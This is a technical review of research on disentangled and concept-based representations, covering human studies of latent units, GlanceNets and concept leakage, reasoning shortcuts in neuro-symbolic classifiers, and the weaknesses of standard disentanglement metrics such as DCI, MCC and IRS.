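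Matching each variable to the right learned unit took fewer labels than accurately predicting the variable's value from that unit. On rendered images of objects, a version that fits flexible curves mismatched only 1% of the variables with 100 labels, but its predictions explained just 40% of the variance in the true values. This rose to 55% with 10,000 labels. With 10 labels, the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

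Users can count on needing fewer labels only if they have reason to believe that the representation is disentangled, and checking that can take more data than naming the factors. Marconato and colleagues told a reviewer that the number of samples needed to estimate EMPIDA, their intervention-based measure of insulation, grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. They said that using a coarser grid of values and changing only single factors should keep the number manageable.

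### Whether people can read disentangled units

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested people directly in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. Participants saw a target picture next to a second picture, which they could change using one slider for each unit of the model. They had to move the sliders until the two pictures agreed by at least 90%, and could skip a picture after 30 seconds of trying. Ross and colleagues expected people who understood the units to match more pictures, and to match them faster.

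Fifteen online workers tried three models of dSprites, each with five units. They matched 15% of the targets using an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild pictures, which had mixed the factors heavily. They matched 51% using a variational autoencoder, which had separated some of the factors, and 75% using sliders for the true factors. Another 15 workers, who worked with curves made by adding a straight line to a wave, matched 34%, 63% and 83% respectively. In both groups, the difference between the autoencoder and the true factors was too large to attribute to chance.

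In a smaller study, participants also described what they were doing. One named all five true factors of dSprites while working on the first picture, but could not tell what the autoencoder's sliders did. People who understood the sliders set them one after another, while the others nudged them and watched the percentage.

Another task in the same project shows that even perfect disentanglement doesn't make every factor readable. Participants looked at still pictures and judged whether one unit was low, medium or high. With the true factors, they were almost always right about shape, size and the slope of a line. For the rotation of a shape and the phase of a wave, they did about as well as random guessing (33%). Both factors are circular, so pictures at the two ends of the scale look nearly identical.

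One factor can also hide another's effect. When a wave is almost flat, changing its frequency barely alters the curve, so participants struggled to see what the frequency unit did. That unit still satisfies D1 and D2 perfectly, because neither condition requires a change in the factor to be visible.

For handwritten digits, which have no list of true factors, Ross and colleagues recruited 105 workers and counted 75% agreement as a match. With five units, workers matched 38% of the targets using the autoencoder and 73% using a model trained with digit labels to keep the digit in its own unit. These figures may understate the label-trained model's advantage, because the study excluded anyone who matched no pictures. With ten units, 88% of workers qualified using the label-trained model and 42% using the autoencoder.

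Ten students also wrote names for the units. Those who used the label-trained model agreed on the digit unit, calling it "number", "digit" or "class", but for one of its other units they wrote "up", "Widthish", "paint white" and "rotate cw, change focus". One student compared the units of another model to a matching game in which "there's not an agreed upon word for it". Students also rated how much they agreed that they understood the label-trained model's units, averaging 3.6 out of 5 among those with five units and 2.4 among those with ten.

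These results are good evidence that mixing makes units harder to use. They provide little evidence about D2, because Ross and colleagues did not compare a monotone unit with a shuffled or sharply curved version of the same factor. Their participants also moved the units and watched the picture, whereas in the name-transfer game a person changes the factors and watches the units. The evidence that people can follow a monotone map comes mainly from function learning.

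Matching a target is also an imperfect measure of understanding. Eight of the ten students said that the percentage did not reflect how similar the digits looked. *LatentGandr* (2026) had the same problem with more complex images. It compares a new interface with the one from *GANSlider* (2022), in which users control an image generator with several unlabelled sliders. Users of the new interface rebuilt target images about as accurately but took longer. Their images often looked closer to the target even when the measured distance was larger.

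Other studies ask people to recognise or name a concept from example images. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 users each answered 18 questions. They either picked the one image out of five that did not belong to a concept or described a concept in one or two words. In one question of the first type, the odd image was both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. A user could answer correctly without knowing whether the concept concerned the kind of animal or its colour, so the naming questions provide information that the others can't.

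People disagree even about much broader descriptions. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), raters judged whether dimensions of vision models were semantic, visual, both or neither. On average, a rater chose the majority's answer 65% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly split the raters into two random halves, the halves typically reached the same majority answer in only 57% of splits. Raters agreed most about dimensions they considered neither semantic nor visual.

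## What concept supervision secures in trained classifiers

In the study by Ross and colleagues, students agreed on a name for the unit that a model had learned from digit labels. An obvious way to get readable units is therefore concept supervision, which means labelling training examples with the concepts people care about and training each unit to match its labels. A size unit trained on labelled sizes would get its name and scale from the labels, so nobody would have to work them out after training.

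Concept labels can fix a unit's meaning only for differences that occur in the training examples. The unit may still respond to anything that stayed constant during training, and the layer that predicts the final label may combine correct concepts in the wrong way. Classifiers trained without concept labels are even less constrained.

### A classifier built for alignment

In 2022, Marconato and colleagues built GlanceNets to put their definition of alignment into practice. A GlanceNet's encoder turns an image into two groups of units. The first group represents concepts that people understand, and the classifier receives only these units, computing a separate weighted sum of them for each class. The second group holds whatever else the decoder needs to rebuild the image.

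The network is trained to rebuild the image and predict the right label. Training also pulls the units of each image towards a typical point for its class, called a prototype, which is meant to encourage disentanglement. A further term in the training objective passes each unit's reading through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and compares the result with the concept label on the same scale. The best reading is 0 for a label of 0.5 and about 1.1 for a label of 0.75. The reading of a unit that fits its labels perfectly therefore rises with its concept, as D2 requires.

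The experiments compared GlanceNets with concept bottleneck models that had the same architecture for the encoder and classifier. They used three data sets:

- **dSprites**, where the label depended on a weighted sum of the continuous factors.
- **MPI3D**, rendered pictures of objects held by a robotic arm. The factors include the object's colour, shape and size and the height of the camera.
- **CelebA**, photographs of celebrities. Marconato and colleagues kept about 127,000 photographs and the ten attributes that concept bottleneck models could fit well.

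The share of training images with concept labels ranged from 1% to 100% in five steps, which gave 15 comparisons. GlanceNets were better aligned than the other model in 13 of them and about as accurate in 14. Alignment was measured with a version of DCI, a score based on how many units a linear formula needs to predict each factor. The advantage in alignment reached 15 percentage points on dSprites and was at least 8 on MPI3D. On CelebA it was almost 8 points when every photograph had concept labels, but neither model aligned well when only 1% did.

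On the two artificial data sets, both models were well aligned using only 1% of the labels. Those data sets contain nearly every combination of factor values, so a unit that responded to the wrong factor would soon contradict a label. The celebrity photographs cover far fewer combinations, and their ten attributes don't fully determine the picture.

### Telling odd from even with detectors for 4 and 5

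Concept leakage occurs when a unit carries information about factors it is not supposed to encode. To test for this, Marconato and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with handwritten digits. They trained two units, one for the digit 4 and one for the digit 5, using only labelled pictures of those digits. They then tried to predict from these two units alone whether other digits were odd or even. Ideal detectors would output "not a 4" and "not a 5" for every other digit, so their outputs could not distinguish odd digits from even ones.

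Leakage here is twice the difference between the classifier's accuracy and 50%, so it ranges from 0% for guessing to 100% for perfect classification. Leakage was about 28% for the concept bottleneck model, which corresponds to an accuracy of 64%, and about 2% for the GlanceNet.

Most of that improvement came from a step that rejects unfamiliar images. A GlanceNet rejects an image if its unit values are too far from every class prototype or if the decoder reconstructs it too poorly. In one illustration, a 3 fails the distance test and an 8 fails the reconstruction test. The thresholds accept 95% of the training images, so the model also rejects a few familiar ones.

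In the leakage test, the GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the images and gave each a random label. Without this step, its leakage returned to around 30%. If the accepted images leaked at that same rate, random labels for the rest would still bring the total down to 0.15 × 30% = 4.5%. The GlanceNet's low leakage therefore comes mainly from rejecting unfamiliar images, and doesn't show that its units contained less information.

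Refusing is still useful because it keeps users from seeing explanations based on readings that have lost their meaning. But better alignment on familiar images did not prevent leakage on unfamiliar ones.

A second test used dSprites. During training, shape, size and rotation varied, but position stayed almost constant near the centre. The new task was to tell whether a shape lay within a certain distance of one corner, which depends only on position. Leakage was 80% for the concept bottleneck model and 98% for the GlanceNet without rejection, although none of their units was supposed to encode position. With rejection, leakage was negligible because the GlanceNet rejected almost every test image.

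This can happen even with complete labels. Suppose a unit's reading is the size plus ten times the distance of the shape to the right of centre. If every training image has its shape at the centre, the second term is always zero and the unit matches every size label. But if a shape of size 0.8 moves 0.4 to the right, the reading becomes 4.8. The unit violates D1, and adding more labelled images with centred shapes would never expose the violation. Marconato and colleagues likewise concluded that more supervision of the same concepts cannot prevent leakage. In this example, images with shapes in different positions would help, because the unit's readings would then differ from the size labels.

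### Why disentangled units cannot leak

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues gave a more general definition of leakage. They consider a label Y that depends only on factors outside the concepts that the units M are supposed to encode. For units that encode size and shape, Y could be whether the shape is on the left or the right. Leakage is then the difference

Λ = best average log-probability of Y using M − best average log-probability of Y without M

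If left and right are equally common, the best prediction without the units gives each side a probability of ½, so the average base-2 log probability of the correct side is −1. If the units determine the side completely, a predictor that uses them can average 0, and the leakage is the difference, one bit. For the concept bottleneck model in the digit test, an accuracy of 64% implies a leakage of at least 0.06 bits.

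The definition assumes that someone has set the outside factors by intervention. Otherwise, in photographs where large shapes tend to be on the right, even a perfect size unit would predict the side and so appear to leak. Moving the shapes at random removes this correlation, so if the units still predict the side, they must be flawed.

Alignment rules out such flaws. If the units satisfy D1, their readings depend only on size, shape and independent noise. After the intervention, position is independent of all three, so the readings are independent of the label and the best predictor gains nothing from them. This proof uses only disentanglement (D1), not D2, so units that encode the six sizes in shuffled order are just as free of leakage as units that list them in order. The absence of leakage is therefore not evidence that a person could interpret the units.

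Leakage can also occur on familiar images. In an example that Marconato and colleagues take from earlier research, a classifier must tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals usually have both, so these concepts shouldn't help. But suppose the fur unit outputs 0.9 for furry cats and 0.8 for furry dogs. Both values round to 1, the correct label for fur, so the unit passes an accuracy check even though its unrounded values separate the animals.

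The earlier research attributed the leak to the use of continuous readings for yes-or-no concepts. Marconato and colleagues attribute it to the failure to separate fur from the other factors that distinguish cats from dogs. The explanations are compatible, because continuous readings can carry the extra information and a violation of D1 introduces it. Rounding the readings would remove the leak in this example, but not in one where the fur unit was wrong about more dogs than cats.

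### What zero leakage does not prove

Marconato and colleagues also argue that leakage can only be zero if the units contain no information about the outside factors. That claim rests on a mistake. Write O for the outside factors and I(A, B) for the mutual information between A and B, the amount that one reveals about the other. Both the preprint by Marconato and colleagues and the published version derive

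I(M, Y) ≥ I(M, O)

from the data-processing inequality, which says that processing a signal cannot add information about where it came from. But the label depends on nothing except the outside factors and chance, so the units can't reveal more about the label than about those factors. The inequality should be

I(M, Y) ≤ I(M, O)

For example, suppose a unit outputs the size as a number from 1 to 6 and adds 10 whenever the shape is in the upper half of the picture. If the label is "left" or "right" and vertical position is independent of horizontal position, the unit cannot help predict the label, so the leakage is zero. But a reading above 10 still shows that the shape is in the upper half. If the labels were "upper" and "lower" instead, the same unit would leak a full bit.

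So zero leakage for one label does not establish D1, although D1 still guarantees zero leakage. Choosing a label that identifies the complete setting of the outside factors repairs the argument, because I(M, Y) and I(M, O) are then equal. A test with a single binary label, such as odd or even, only measures how well the units predict that label.

### Right labels from the wrong concepts

Concept labels are expensive, so many classifiers learn from the final labels alone. Neuro-symbolic predictors add a logical rule to make up for the missing concept labels. A neural network, the concept extractor, turns the input into concepts, and an inference layer applies the rule to them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car that learns from pictures labelled "stop" or "go", with the rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian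 or a red light.

Because either concept is enough to make the car stop, the extractor can confuse them in at least two ways and still predict every label correctly. This is a reasoning shortcut, a solution that reaches the right labels through unintended concepts.

A classifier could swap the concepts, so that the unit called "red light" responds to pedestrians and the unit called "pedestrian" responds to red lights. Each unit still tracks one factor perfectly, and only the names are wrong. A few labelled pictures would reveal the swap, and exchanging the names would correct it.

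Alternatively, the "red light" unit could respond to both pedestrians and red lights while the "pedestrian" unit stays off. This violates D1, because a pedestrian changes the "red light" unit even when the traffic light stays the same. Renaming the unit wouldn't help, because its value doesn't distinguish a pedestrian from a red light.

Both errors become dangerous when the rule changes. Suppose that in an emergency the car may pass a red light if no pedestrians are on the street. If a pedestrian appears while no traffic light is red, the "pedestrian" unit stays off under either error, and the car may drive on. The car's earlier correct decisions would not have revealed the problem. Marconato and colleagues also point out that designers sometimes use software to verify that a car always stops for pedestrians. That proof is about the unit called "pedestrian", so it is worthless if the unit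 responds to something else.

The words "pedestrian" and "red light" in the rule easily mislead people into assuming that the symbols carry those meanings. Programmers ordinarily decide what a symbol means, but in a neuro-symbolic predictor the network learns which inputs activate the symbol, and training only requires the final answers to be right.

### The parity of two digits

Bortolotti and colleagues extend the idea to classifiers that also learn the rule. In their main example, the input is a pair of handwritten digits, and the label is 1 if their sum is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, 3 and 8 have the label 1 because their sum is 11.

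The extractor can get every label right without recognising individual digits, by reading all even digits as 0 and all odd digits as 1. The pair (3, 8) then becomes (1, 0), whose sum is also odd. Each unit still depends on only one of the two digits, so this solution satisfies the weaker definition of disentanglement, but it is not invertible. A digit chosen at random from ten carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits and its parity carries only one, so later steps cannot distinguish a 3 from a 7.

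This solution also lacks what Bortolotti and colleagues call the intended semantics, even though that standard allows concepts to be reordered and their values to be invertibly relabelled. For instance, an extractor could meet the standard while reading every digit as one higher, with 9 becoming 0, as long as the inference layer reversed this shift before applying the rule. A person who took the readings at face value would get every digit wrong.

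A classifier that learns its own rule may replace the rule as well as the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues trained classifiers on pairs that never had an even digit followed by an odd one. On the remaining pairs, the difference between the two parity readings always gives the right label:

| Digits | Correct label | Parity readings | First reading minus second | In training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
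| 7, 3 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 4, 8 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 7, 4 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 4, 7 | 1 | 0, 1 | −1 | No |

Subtraction is simpler than adding two digits and checking whether the sum is odd, and it fails only on the pairs left out of training.

### How many shortcuts there are

Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the classifier learns it, for digits from 0 to 4. Their more detailed figures, 63 and about 111,000, fit digits from 0 to 3 instead.

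The smaller number is easy to reconstruct. With the parity rule fixed, an extractor can replace each of the four digits with either of the two digits of the same parity, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possibilities. It can instead replace all four with digits of the opposite parity, because changing the parity of both digits in a sum leaves the sum's parity unchanged. This adds another 16 possibilities, for a total of 32. Reporting the two digits in reverse order doubles the total to 64, and one of these solutions is correct.

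The larger number overstates the problem. Suppose an extractor uses only two of the four values, one for even digits and one for odd. The inference layer then receives only 4 of the 16 possible pairs of values. Its answers for the other 12 can be anything, so this one extractor can be combined with 2¹² = 4,096 rules that behave identically on the data. When Bortolotti and colleagues count such equivalent rules as one, about 127 shortcuts remain, roughly twice as many as with the fixed rule. With eight digit values, the gap widens to about 262,000 shortcuts with the fixed rule and 4.2 million without it.

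Some tasks have no shortcuts. If the label is the sum of the digits instead of its parity, an extractor that confused 3 with 7 would give the same answer for 3 + 1 and 7 + 1. It must therefore keep all ten digits distinct, and can vary only in which label it gives each one.

For tasks like this, Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a classifier that fits the data perfectly has the intended semantics. The theorem assumes that the input determines the concepts and that the concepts determine the label. It also assumes that the inference layer never becomes more confident by spreading probability over several concept values.

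### High label scores with low concept scores

Bortolotti and colleagues tested six classifiers on the parity task, training them on all pairs of digits without concept labels. The label and concept scores are F1 scores, which reach 1 only if the classifier finds every example of each value without false alarms. Collapse measures how much the extractor merges different digits.

| Classifier | Rule | Label score | Concept score | Collapse |
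| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepProbLog | Given | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Concept bottleneck model | Learned | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Self-explainable neural network | Learned | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | Learned | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning with probabilistic logic | Learned | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Ensemble with several concept extractors | Learned | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

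Before scoring, Bortolotti and colleagues matched each extractor's values to the true digits in the most favourable way, so relabelled digits don't explain the low concept scores. The classifiers therefore fail even the lenient standard, as well as any standard that also requires the readings to be in order.

The scores of the two Deep Symbolic Learning models are almost exactly what the parity shortcut would produce. If all even digits share one reading, the matching can assign that reading to only one of them, say 4. The classifier then finds every 4, but only a fifth of the images it labels 4 are 4s, so the F1 score for that digit is 2 × 0.2 × 1/(0.2 + 1) ≈ 0.33. One odd digit gets the same score and the other eight digits get 0, for an average of 0.07. Using only two of the ten values also gives a collapse of 0.80.

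The self-explainable network, which learns to reconstruct its input as well as classify it, kept the digits apart but matched them to the right values only about half the time. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the lack of collapse to the network's more powerful inference layer, not to reconstruction, which did not help the other classifiers they tried it on.

The learned rules were no better than the concepts. When Bortolotti and colleagues fed the true digits into the inference layers, using the same matching, the scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, while guessing would give about 0.5.

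When the label was the sum instead, the same six classifiers had concept scores between 0.80 and 0.99, as would be expected without shortcuts. But a variant of the concept bottleneck model, trained without a term that encourages it to use a range of concept values, scored 0.98 on the sums and only 0.74 on the digits. A task without shortcuts makes good concepts more likely, but training may still produce poor ones.

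### Labels for the concepts, the rule or both

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. According to Bortolotti and colleagues, complete labels for every concept provably prevent the extractor from learning the wrong ones. The theorem covers only concepts with discrete values and classifiers that have learned their task perfectly, so it does not contradict the leakage experiments, in which fully labelled units still carried information about position. A unit that outputs one of ten digits cannot carry extra information, whereas a continuous output can. The dSprites experiment also tested the units on positions that never occurred in training, where the labels did not constrain their outputs.

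A model that learns the correct concepts can still learn an incorrect rule. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model on the parity task, leaving out pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one, and varied the kind of supervision. Rule labels give the inference layer the correct answer for specific pairs of true digits.

| Extra supervision | Label score on familiar pairs | Label score on missing pairs |
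| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule labels | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without concept labels, the model got nearly all the missing pairs wrong, which is much worse than guessing and is the result expected if the model used the subtraction shortcut. Rule labels alone did not help, because a correct rule for digits is useless when the extractor outputs something other than the digits.

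With concept labels, the remaining error was mainly in the rule. The model's inference layer learns a separate weight for each pair of digit values, so training on (7, 4) does not determine its answer for (4, 7). Supervising both the concepts and the rule solved the task, presumably because the rule labels covered all 100 pairs of digits, including those missing from the images. Even then, the inference layer scored only 0.69 on the missing pairs when given the true digits, and its score varied widely between training runs.

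Bortolotti and colleagues tried three remedies that take less effort than labelling concepts, with little success: making the model rebuild its input, encouraging it to use all its concept values equally, and contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent altered versions of the same image similarly. None of these improved the concepts or the rule beyond what concept labels achieved, even in combination. Contrastive learning did keep the model from merging digits, so it helped with invertibility but not with attaching the right value to each digit.

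Supervising the rule is practical for 100 pairs of digits but not for much larger tasks. Bortolotti and colleagues also used computer-generated scenes of two to four objects, each with one of eight colours, three shapes, two materials and two sizes. An annotator who labels concepts has to recognise only 15 values, but the rule has to cover 96² + 96³ + 96⁴ combinations, or about 86 million. The researchers supplied correct answers for at most 500 of them, and the learned rule did not generalise to the rest.

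## Whether standard scores can tell the two properties apart

GlanceNets were judged better aligned than concept bottleneck models because they scored higher on a version of DCI, a disentanglement metric. A high score on this kind of metric might mean that each unit follows one factor (D1), that it also follows that factor monotonically (D2), or neither, depending on which maps can get the maximum score.

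Most of the literature relies on the same few scores. Joshi and colleagues, who devised the circuit example, searched for papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA from 2020 to 2025 and found 62. Of these, 25 used the mean correlation coefficient, nine used R² and two used DCI. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) still uses the mean correlation coefficient to check the recovery of single factors and R² for groups of factors.

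### From units to a single number

Eastwood and Williams (2018) introduced DCI in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. The letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The disentanglement part takes four steps:

1. For each factor, train a probe, a small model that predicts the factor from all the units.
2. Measure how important each unit is to each prediction. In a linear probe, the importance is the absolute value of the unit's weight, with all variables on the same scale. In a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it is the share of the trees' splits that use the unit.
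3. For each unit, convert its importances for the K factors into shares p₁ to p_K that add up to 1, and calculate 1 + Σ pₖ log_K pₖ.
4. Average the results over the units, giving more weight to units with a larger total importance.

A unit that helps predict only one factor scores 1, and a unit that is equally important for all factors scores 0. A unit whose importance is split 0.9 to 0.1 between two factors scores 0.53. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor, measuring how far its prediction depends on a single unit. Informativeness is the probes' prediction error, which Eastwood and Williams report separately.

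The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) needs no probe. A researcher calculates the absolute correlation between every unit and every factor, then pairs units with factors so that the total is as large as possible. The MCC is the average over these pairs. With the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, reordering the units or changing their scale or sign doesn't affect the score. With Spearman's rank correlation, applying any other monotone map to a unit doesn't affect it either.

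Linear R² is the share of each factor's variance that a linear probe explains, averaged over the factors. The probe can use all the units at once, so it can undo any invertible linear mixture of the factors, and such a mixture scores 1.

The interventional robustness score (IRS) of Suter and colleagues is one minus a ratio. The numerator, EMPIDA, is the average worst-case shift in a unit when its paired factor stays fixed and the others change. The denominator is the unit's largest departure from its average when all factors may change. Each unit is paired with the factor that gives it the highest score.

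The table compares the scores on an example where size and position each take six values, numbered 1 to 6, and every combination occurs once. In the first three rows, one unit gives the position exactly and the other encodes size as the row's label describes. In the last row, one unit is the sum of size and position, and the other is their difference.

| Encoding | DCI, linear | DCI, trees | MCC, Pearson | MCC, rank | Linear R² | IRS |
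| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cubed size | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Shuffled size | 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Folded size | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Sum and difference | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.50 |

DCI disentanglement and IRS detect mixing, which violates D1, but their scores stay perfect when size is shuffled or folded. Linear R² detects the shuffling and folding but not the mixing. Only MCC with rank correlation gives a perfect score to the encoding that satisfies both conditions and to no other.

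A lower MCC is hard to interpret, however. The shuffled sizes score 0.51 because the position unit contributes 1 and the size unit contributes 0.03. If the size unit instead returned numbers unrelated to size, the score would be about the same. The mixed units violate D1 and still score higher than the shuffled ones. Noise also lowers the score. A unit that outputs the size number plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 satisfies both conditions, but its Pearson correlation with size is only 0.86.

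### Perfect disentanglement from a useless probe

The linear probe gives the unit with shuffled sizes a perfect score of 1, even though a linear formula can't decode size from it. The best weight for predicting size from that unit is −0.03, and the prediction explains less than 0.1% of the variance. The score is perfect because the unit's weight for predicting position is zero, so dividing by the total turns importances of 0.03 and 0 into shares of 1 and 0. If the encoder shuffled the positions as well, both probes would be almost useless, but the representation would still get a perfect score.

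Marconato and colleagues called this linear version of DCI "alignment" in 2022 and argued a year later that it covers both conditions, because a linear formula that predicts each factor accurately from its own unit implies D1 and D2. That is true, but the disentanglement score doesn't include the accuracy. They also pointed out that linear DCI can't account for monotone maps that curve. In the table, the curve lowers only the fit. The linear probe explains 88% of the variance in size from the cubed unit, while the disentanglement score is 1 for both the cubed and shuffled units.

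The 2022 paper does report the fit separately, as 1 − 6 × the mean squared error, with every factor rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Random guessing scores 0, but always guessing the average scores 0.5 for a factor spread evenly over its range and 0.3 for six evenly spaced sizes. The shuffled unit also scores 0.3, so that score is not evidence of information about size.

Another reason to doubt the published GlanceNets scores is that Marconato and colleagues describe a linear probe but, for dSprites and MPI3D, used the built-in DCI code from a library by Locatello and colleagues. That code normally trains boosted trees, which can decode shuffled sizes perfectly, so high scores from it would support D1 without testing D2.

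*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) shows what a perfect result implies, assuming as many units as factors, perfect disentanglement and completeness, and probes that make no errors. If the probes are linear and all variables are on the same scale, the units equal the factors up to order and sign, which implies both D1 and D2. If the probes are flexible, the units equal the factors only up to order and an invertible map for each factor. The result for flexible probes also requires an importance measure that is zero only when the probe ignores a unit, and measures based on average performance may not meet this requirement.

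The choice of probe also changes the scores of real models. Eastwood and Williams trained several models on pictures of a teapot that varied in colour and pose. When they replaced a linear probe with a random forest, the disentanglement score of a variational autoencoder rose from 0.67 to 0.86 and the prediction error fell from 0.37 to 0.09. The models spread one factor, the camera angle, over several units, some of which resembled its sine or cosine, and a linear probe couldn't combine them to recover the angle.

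Eastwood and colleagues scored about a million photographs of a robotic arm without an encoder, treating each pixel value as a unit. With a random forest as the probe, the raw pixels scored 0.84 for disentanglement, while a β-VAE, a model designed to disentangle, scored 0.39. With a neural network as the probe, the pixels scored 0.22 and the β-VAE 0.46.

### How large a probe has to be

Eastwood and colleagues add a score for ease of use, which they call explicitness. They train probes of increasing capacity, such as deeper trees, and plot error against capacity. Explicitness is 1 if the simplest probe does as well as any other, and it falls as the area between the curve and a horizontal line through its lowest point grows.

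With trees, this comes close to a test of D2. A tree splits the readings at thresholds, so only their order matters. For six sizes in order, a single split just above the third-lowest reading removes 77% of the squared error, and the figure is the same when the readings are the sizes cubed. For the shuffled sizes, the best single split removes only 15%.

But explicitness means little without the prediction error. A constant unit scores 1, because no larger probe improves on the simplest one. The score also depends on the type of probe. Evenly mixed factors scored 1 with neural networks, whose simplest version is linear, and 0.72 with random forests.

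Across 30 representations, explicitness correlated with performance on new tasks at 0.96 when linear models did the tasks and at 0.88 when shallow forests did them. Disentanglement and completeness predicted the linear models' performance much less well. These results are about how easily programs can use a representation, since Eastwood and colleagues did not test whether people found the explicit ones easier to read.

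### Separate tests for D1 and D2

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues recommended measuring the two conditions separately. They suggested using IRS to check D1 and find which unit belongs to which factor, then checking D2 for each matched pair.

IRS suits the first task because it measures the worst case. Suter and colleagues compared 50 units from five models. One unit followed scale on average but also shifted with position and orientation. It ranked in the top 18% by DCI-style importances but in the bottom 4% by IRS. A probe can miss such shifts if they are rare or if several factors each contribute a little.

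The two scores also ranked whole models differently. Of the five models, β-TCVAE scored highest on IRS (0.72) and lowest on the importance-based score (0.16). Suter and colleagues attribute the low score partly to how few units the model used, because the importance-based score was a simple average over all units, active or not. They recommend using both kinds of score.

For D2, Marconato and colleagues suggest comparing distances. A researcher changes one factor from g to g′ while keeping the others fixed, then records the squared distance between g and g′ and the squared distance between the average readings they produce. After many such changes, the researcher calculates Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of distances. A high correlation means that larger changes in the factor produce larger changes in the units.

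That is a different property from monotonicity. Suppose a unit's reading is e^g, which always rises with g. Increasing g from 0 to 1 changes the reading by 1.72, but increasing it from 2 to 2.5, a step half as large, changes the reading by 4.79. These pairs are therefore in opposite orders in the two lists, so the test penalises a unit that satisfies D2 perfectly.

The next table applies the test to all 15 pairs of the six sizes. The last column gives the rank correlation between the sizes and the readings.

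| Readings for sizes 1 to 6 | Satisfies D2? | Distance test | Rank correlation of values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cubed: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, 216 | Yes | 0.79 | 1 |
| Exponential: 2.7, 7.4, 20, 55, 148, 403 | Yes | 0.67 | 1 |
| Levelling off: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | No | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Shuffled: 4, 1, 6, 3, 5, 2 | No | −0.43 | −0.03 |

The distance test does detect the shuffled sizes, but it ranks the unit that levels off, which violates D2, above two units that satisfy it, so no threshold could separate the units correctly. The test may still be useful to someone who wants equal steps in size to produce similar steps in the reading, since it rewards maps that are nearly straight.

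D2 itself has a simpler test. The researcher calculates the unit's average reading at each value of the factor and checks whether the averages always rise or always fall as the factor increases. The absolute rank correlation between the factor values and these averages is 1 exactly when they do. One advantage of distances is that they can compare several units at once, which this test can't do because the joint readings of several units have no single order.

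Marconato and colleagues add that no existing score suits factors that influence one another, or human concepts in general. The separate tests therefore apply most directly when people already understand the generative factors and can set each one independently.

### Scores for encoders with known answers

In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues tested the scores on encoders whose quality they knew in advance. They drew random factors and computed the units from them with a chosen formula, such as one that rescaled, mixed or dropped factors, instead of training an encoder. Any wrong score therefore had to come from the measure itself. Most experiments used five factors and 1,000 samples, with results averaged over five repetitions.

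The first problem was correlation between factors. As it increased, the MCC of a linearly mixed encoder rose as high as 0.97, although the mixing stayed the same. Suppose, for example, that a unit equals size plus half the position, both measured in standard deviations. If the two factors are independent, the unit's correlation with size is 0.89. If they have a correlation of 0.9, position mostly rises and falls with size, and the unit's correlation with size is 0.99. But moving the shape without changing its size would still change the unit as much as it would if the factors were independent.

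DCI disentanglement had the opposite weakness, falling to nearly zero for even moderate mixing, so a mildly mixed encoder was hard to distinguish from a useless one. Joshi and colleagues recommend R² when factors are correlated because its value stays stable. But R² is stable here because linear mixing never affects it, so it can confirm that the units contain the factors but can't test D1.

A second group of experiments removed factors. With ten independent factors and one remaining unit, the MCC was still 1 because it averages only over matched pairs, while R² was about 0.1.

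The paper is inconsistent about DCI in this case. According to a proof and the summary of results, disentanglement stays perfect when nine of the ten factors are lost, but the caption to the detailed results describes a steady decline. Different ways of normalising the importances could explain this. In the proof, a lost factor has an importance of zero for every unit and drops out of the average, so the surviving unit scores 1. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood and colleagues instead require the importances for each factor to add up to 1. The only remaining unit then has an importance of 1 for all ten factors, including the nine it carries no information about, and scores 0.

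An encoder can drop a factor without losing information if the remaining factors determine it. When one factor was the cube of another, R² and DCI correctly stayed near 1 after the encoder dropped the cube. When a factor depended on two others together, as voltage depends on current and resistance, R² and DCI fell as if dropping it had lost information. The MCC stayed at 1 in both cases, as it does when an encoder drops an independent factor.

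When representations had more units than factors, some scores were too low and others too high. Joshi and colleagues encoded each factor in its own group of units, for instance as a sine and a cosine, so that the group determined the factor but no single unit did. The MCC fell from about 0.85 with two units per factor to 0.65 with ten. When the units were linear mixtures of the factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to 0.80 with ten, although every unit still mixed the factors.

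Finally, the researchers replaced the units with random numbers. With half as many units as samples, and as many factors as units, the MCC was 0.83. MCC uses the best match for each factor, and with few samples, some unit will match any factor well by chance. R² stayed near zero because they calculated it on samples that were not used to train the probe.

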